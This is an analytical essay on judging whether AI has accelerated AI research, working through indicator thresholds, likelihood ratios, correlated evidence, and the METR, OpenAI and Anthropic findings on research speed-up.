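Both the size and the cause of the speed-up were uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace. Whether this meets the policy's condition about cause depends on whether the condition refers to what started the acceleration or what sustains it.

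On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the "or" in the policy means that an expectation can meet the threshold even if observations don't. But outsiders can't check the expectation. The filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of redactions.

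### Choosing k from the costs

How many indicators to require depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let π be the chance, before looking at the indicators, that progress has accelerated. For a given k, let F be the false-alarm rate and D the chance of detecting a real acceleration. If a false alarm costs A and a miss costs M, the expected cost is

(1 − π) · F · A + π · (1 − D) · M.

For the ten indicators whose errors correlate at 0.6, with π at 20%, requiring four to agree gives the lowest expected loss if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule requires only one indicator. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, it requires eight. Two people can therefore agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether "AI has accelerated" because they weigh the two errors differently.

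Much of what Anthropic plans to do when its threshold is reached would be useful even after a false alarm. Zinner lists recording critical development work, stepping up security research, testing models' alignment more systematically and publishing reports for outside review. A low k suits these measures. Halting development for months would be much more expensive if nothing had changed, which justifies a higher k or a second round of evidence first. A company can let one or two indicators trigger an investigation and require more of them to agree before it takes the most expensive steps.

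The company shouldn't be the only one to choose k, the number of indicators that must agree. It suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, in lost time and revenue, while the public would suffer much of the harm from a missed acceleration. A company that considered only its own losses would set k too high, even if it reported every indicator accurately.

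## Weighing evidence of different kinds

A counting rule needs every indicator to pass or fail a test, but some of the most discussed evidence about AI acceleration can't be tested this way. A staff survey, the price of renting AI chips and an outside investigator's judgment have no common scale and don't produce p-values. An analyst can still ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under different explanations.

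### How far a finding favours one explanation

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another:

P(finding, if the first explanation is true) / P(finding, if the second is true).

Multiplying the odds held before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose staff would report large productivity gains at 90% of AI companies where AI has greatly sped up research, and at 60% of the others, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A finding that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks striking.

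The combined ratio for two findings is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second given the first. An analyst can multiply the two separate ratios only if the findings are independent given each explanation, meaning that once we suppose an explanation is true, knowing the first finding does not help predict the second. A repeat survey of the same staff is not independent in this way, because whatever inflated the first answers will probably inflate the next. After a first survey showed large gains, a repeat might show them 95% of the time at a company with a real speed-up and 90% of the time at one without, which makes its ratio 1.06 instead of 1.5.

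The discount for correlation is simple to calculate when n equally precise measurements have normal errors that correlate at ρ and each explanation predicts a particular value. The analyst adds the logarithms of the separate likelihood ratios and divides the sum by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same factor that reduces the effective number of indicators. Two findings with likelihood ratios of 4 would have a combined ratio of 16 if they were independent, but only 16^(1/1.6), or about 5.7, at a correlation of 0.6.

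Reports that repeat someone else's finding are not further evidence for it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, told Associated Press readers that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure came from METR, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has already counted METR's assessment.

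### Whether progress sped up, and whether AI was the cause

The claim that progress has sped up is separate from the claim that AI is driving the speed-up, so the analyst needs to compare at least three explanations: no lasting speed-up, a speed-up mainly from other causes, and a speed-up mainly from AI doing AI research. The example below uses invented probabilities and assumes the findings are independent given each explanation. The last three columns show the probability of each explanation after each finding.

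| Finding | Chance if no speed-up | Chance if other causes | Chance if AI | No speed-up | Other causes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| A capability index steepens | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Staff report large gains | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Experiments per researcher level off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 47% | 35% |

The probability of a speed-up has risen from 40% to 82%, almost entirely because of the index. But the index did not help distinguish between the two causes, and the other findings left AI slightly less likely than other causes. If the analyst now added a repeat of the staff survey and treated it as independent, AI would become the more likely cause, at 45% to 40%. With the discounted chances of 95% and 90%, other causes would remain more likely, at 46% to 37%.

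The real indicators divide in much the same way. These gradings are judgments:

| Indicator | Has progress sped up? | Is AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability indices | Strong, if the scale is sound | Weak, since any cause would steepen them |
| Pretraining loss | Strong, for one stage of training | Weak |
| Growth in training compute | None alone | Strong, if it excludes the main rival cause |
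| Revenue | Weak | Almost none |
| Chip rental prices | Weak | Weak |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Weak | Moderate, after a discount for optimism |
| Code per engineer | Weak | Weak, since it shows use more than results |
| Experiments per researcher | Weak | Moderate |

### Todd's review

Todd worked through four of these kinds of evidence soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On benchmarks, Todd used the model's AECI score to estimate that its time horizon would be about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The 40-hour figure is longer than any task in METR's suite. Because both estimates come from the AECI score, they aren't further evidence of a jump beyond the score itself.

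Todd offered four explanations for the jump. First, it might be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with competitors. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested it was about five times larger. Third, models might be learning general skills of planning and error correction, in which case time horizons would keep growing faster. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. A high benchmark score is likely under all four explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

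For researcher productivity, Todd used Anthropic's staff surveys. Staff reported a median speed-up of 2 times with Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean of 4 times with Mythos Preview. In another survey, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but getting four hours' work from every technical employee in each hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. Because research also needs compute, that gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

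Todd's best argument was that Mythos Preview's own fourfold gain, even if real, came too late to explain its score, because staff built it with the help of earlier models. Only the smaller gain from models like Opus 4.6 could have contributed.

Revenue and chip prices were weaker evidence that research had sped up. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. The price of renting chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. We would expect both changes if customers had taken up coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision), whether or not research had sped up. Because the two changes share that cause, the price rise adds little evidence beyond the revenue growth.

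Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible but couldn't rule out the others. That seems a fair reading of the evidence available at the time. METR later got access to Anthropic's compute data, which weakened the second explanation.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR based its overall verdict in November on its slope estimate and on an eleven-week review in which its staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data. It estimated that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks was about double the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called that share substantially uncertain.

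In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a log scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total speed-up was 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it was threefold. If AI's share of a doubling was only half, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.4-fold.

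A figure of 1.7 was far above expectations. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of the group's models, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Raising a 4% probability just to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new forecasts, so those forecasts don't corroborate it. Mowshowitz argues that anyone so surprised had started from too low an estimate, since Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was already at least 1.5.

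Cotra checked whether the verdict was consistent with what researchers say. Doubling the pace of progress at first takes a four- to ninefold speed-up of labour. Sustaining that pace takes more, perhaps tenfold by now, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. The match is encouraging but deserves only a small likelihood ratio. Calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, as METR noted from its own research when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's investigators had also seen staff surveys, so their verdict probably already reflects this evidence.

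Someone who accepts the speed-up but doubts AI's role in it needs another explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three steps: better models supply more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson argues that doubting one step requires more confidence in another. For example, if AI didn't supply much extra labour, the same effort must now be producing more progress than before. Reinforcement learning may have had this effect for a while.

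### OpenAI's figures on its own research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, how much code they produce and how many experiments they run. Its results were very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and passed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

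Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues for less confidence in METR's conclusions because the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Over the same period, researchers' use of agents had risen about 900% since July, and code per contributor had followed a similar curve to about eight times its earlier level. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace at one company, it should have had a visible effect at the other.

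The success rates support the same conclusion. If AI's only effect were to do some of researchers' tasks instantly, it would have to do three-quarters of their work to produce a fourfold gain in labour, and 89% to produce a ninefold gain. Agents that fail more than half of tasks lasting a few hours are probably far from doing that much.

One reasonable reply is that an agent's failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time, so even a 46% success rate can save many hours. Another is that a count of experiments doesn't measure their size or quality. If compute limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, better assistance would lead to better-chosen experiments and leave the count flat. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had already warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching the growth in code and experiments. Flat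 experiment counts are therefore moderate evidence against a large AI effect at OpenAI, and weaker evidence about Anthropic, where METR found no obvious bottleneck.

### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Days later, OpenAI published a series that appeared to show the opposite. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of one). A lower loss means better predictions.

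*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR's analysis should have included ordinary catching up, which gw calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute it had in reserve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Brockman's remark came months before anyone outside could see the bend, so nobody invented it to explain the chart. This favours catching up over an AI-driven speed-up,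 though the two could have happened together.

The series also supports gw in another way. At the two fitted rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the first three and a quarter years and 0.12 in the next nine months. That averages just under 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate. If OpenAI was only working through a backlog, the decline should slow to about that average once the backlog runs out. If something lasting has changed, the decline should stay near 0.156 a year. Until then, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

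The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some early progress and inflated the ratio of seven. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen text is small.

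Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

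The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the ECI and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could become much better at predicting the next token while gaining less from a long chain of reasoning. If so, the sevenfold change describes pretraining at one company and should be discounted in an estimate of overall progress.

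### Benchmarks and real research work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares the length of real research task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length that its ECI score implies on METR's scale. For the same models, the benchmark-based length is 33 times the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's. If the benchmark-based length is instead taken from the best model available on 1 September, which has an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, and the real horizons would be only 12 and 9 minutes. The same-model comparison is fairer, and it still shows a very large gap.

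Naam lists three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some real tasks may be impossible. The last matters more than it seems. Suppose 15% of research tasks would fail whatever the model did, perhaps because the idea was wrong. To complete 80% of all tasks, the model must complete 94% of the rest, which means odds of success of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14 hours at even odds and one hour at 4 to 1. On METR's fitted curve, raising the odds to 16 to 1 would shorten the horizon by another factor of 14, to about four minutes.

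Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap at 80% success, but at 50% success the same 15% share of impossible tasks would only halve the horizon. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Todd gives a horizon of 14 hours on METR's tasks for Opus 4.6, an older model, so impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap.

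A gap in level doesn't show whether progress has sped up. To judge whether it has, Naam relies on growth between June and October, when OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But four months is short, and OpenAI had said in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length became harder, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' abilities.

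METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so Naam could be right about messy work without contradicting the doubling. His view conflicts more with the claim that agents produced 80% of the speed-up. AI research is itself messy work, and if agents are reliable there only on very short tasks, that claim is harder to believe.

### Evidence that readers cannot inspect

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers have only METR's statement of what the redacted evidence supports, so the relevant likelihood ratio is the one for that statement. It depends on how likely METR would be to make the statement if it were false.

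Suppose the hidden evidence favours AI as the main cause by 100 to 1, and there is a 10% chance that METR would reach that conclusion whatever the truth, because of a mistake or a misleading selection of data. If AI is the main cause, METR almost certainly says so. If it isn't, METR still says so with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or about 0.11. For readers, METR's conclusion therefore favours AI as the main cause by about 9 to 1, and this ratio couldn't exceed 10 to 1 however strong the hidden evidence was.

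Several facts affect how far to trust that 10%. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful reading is less likely. However, Anthropic chose what to redact and dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

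Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers. Details of successful new methods would help them most, so the hidden evidence probably favours acceleration more than the visible evidence does. But METR already took the hidden evidence into account in its verdict, so adjusting the verdict for it would count it twice.

The same caution applies when hidden evidence becomes public. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve. METR's investigators had seen pretraining data during their visit, so the curve may be part of the evidence behind the verdict. Publication is still valuable because it lets outsiders check METR's interpretation. If checks of all the hidden evidence reduced the chance of an unreliable verdict from 10% to 2%, the ratio in the example would rise from 9 to 34 without any new data. Naam is therefore right to call for Anthropic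 to publish as much as OpenAI has.

### Weights chosen after the results

Analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing likelihood ratios, because nobody can look up the chance that the number of experiments levels off when AI is speeding up research. In the three-explanation example, an analyst who disliked the result could decide afterwards that the experiment count was uninformative. That change would raise the probability that AI is the main cause from 35% to 52%, but the probability of a speed-up only from 82% to 87%. Conclusions about the cause depend more on such judgments than conclusions about whether progress sped up, so they need more protection from hindsight.

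One protection is to work out what the opposite result would have meant. In the example, levelling off had a probability of 0.3 if AI was the cause and 0.6 if something else was. A continued rise must then have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, which favours AI as the cause by a ratio of 1.75. So anyone who would have dismissed a continued rise as mere activity can't count the levelling off as evidence against METR.

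Naming indicators in advance helps only if the analyst also says how to read them. Todd listed five to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos 5 then scored above the old trend line, but the improvement from Mythos Preview was at about the old pace. Todd's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as above trend.

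A better list would give the probability of each possible result under each explanation. For example, before OpenAI's next report, Naam, Grendel1209 and METR's staff could each write down the probability that experiments per researcher will rise by 50% if AI is the main cause of the speed-up, and the probability if it isn't.
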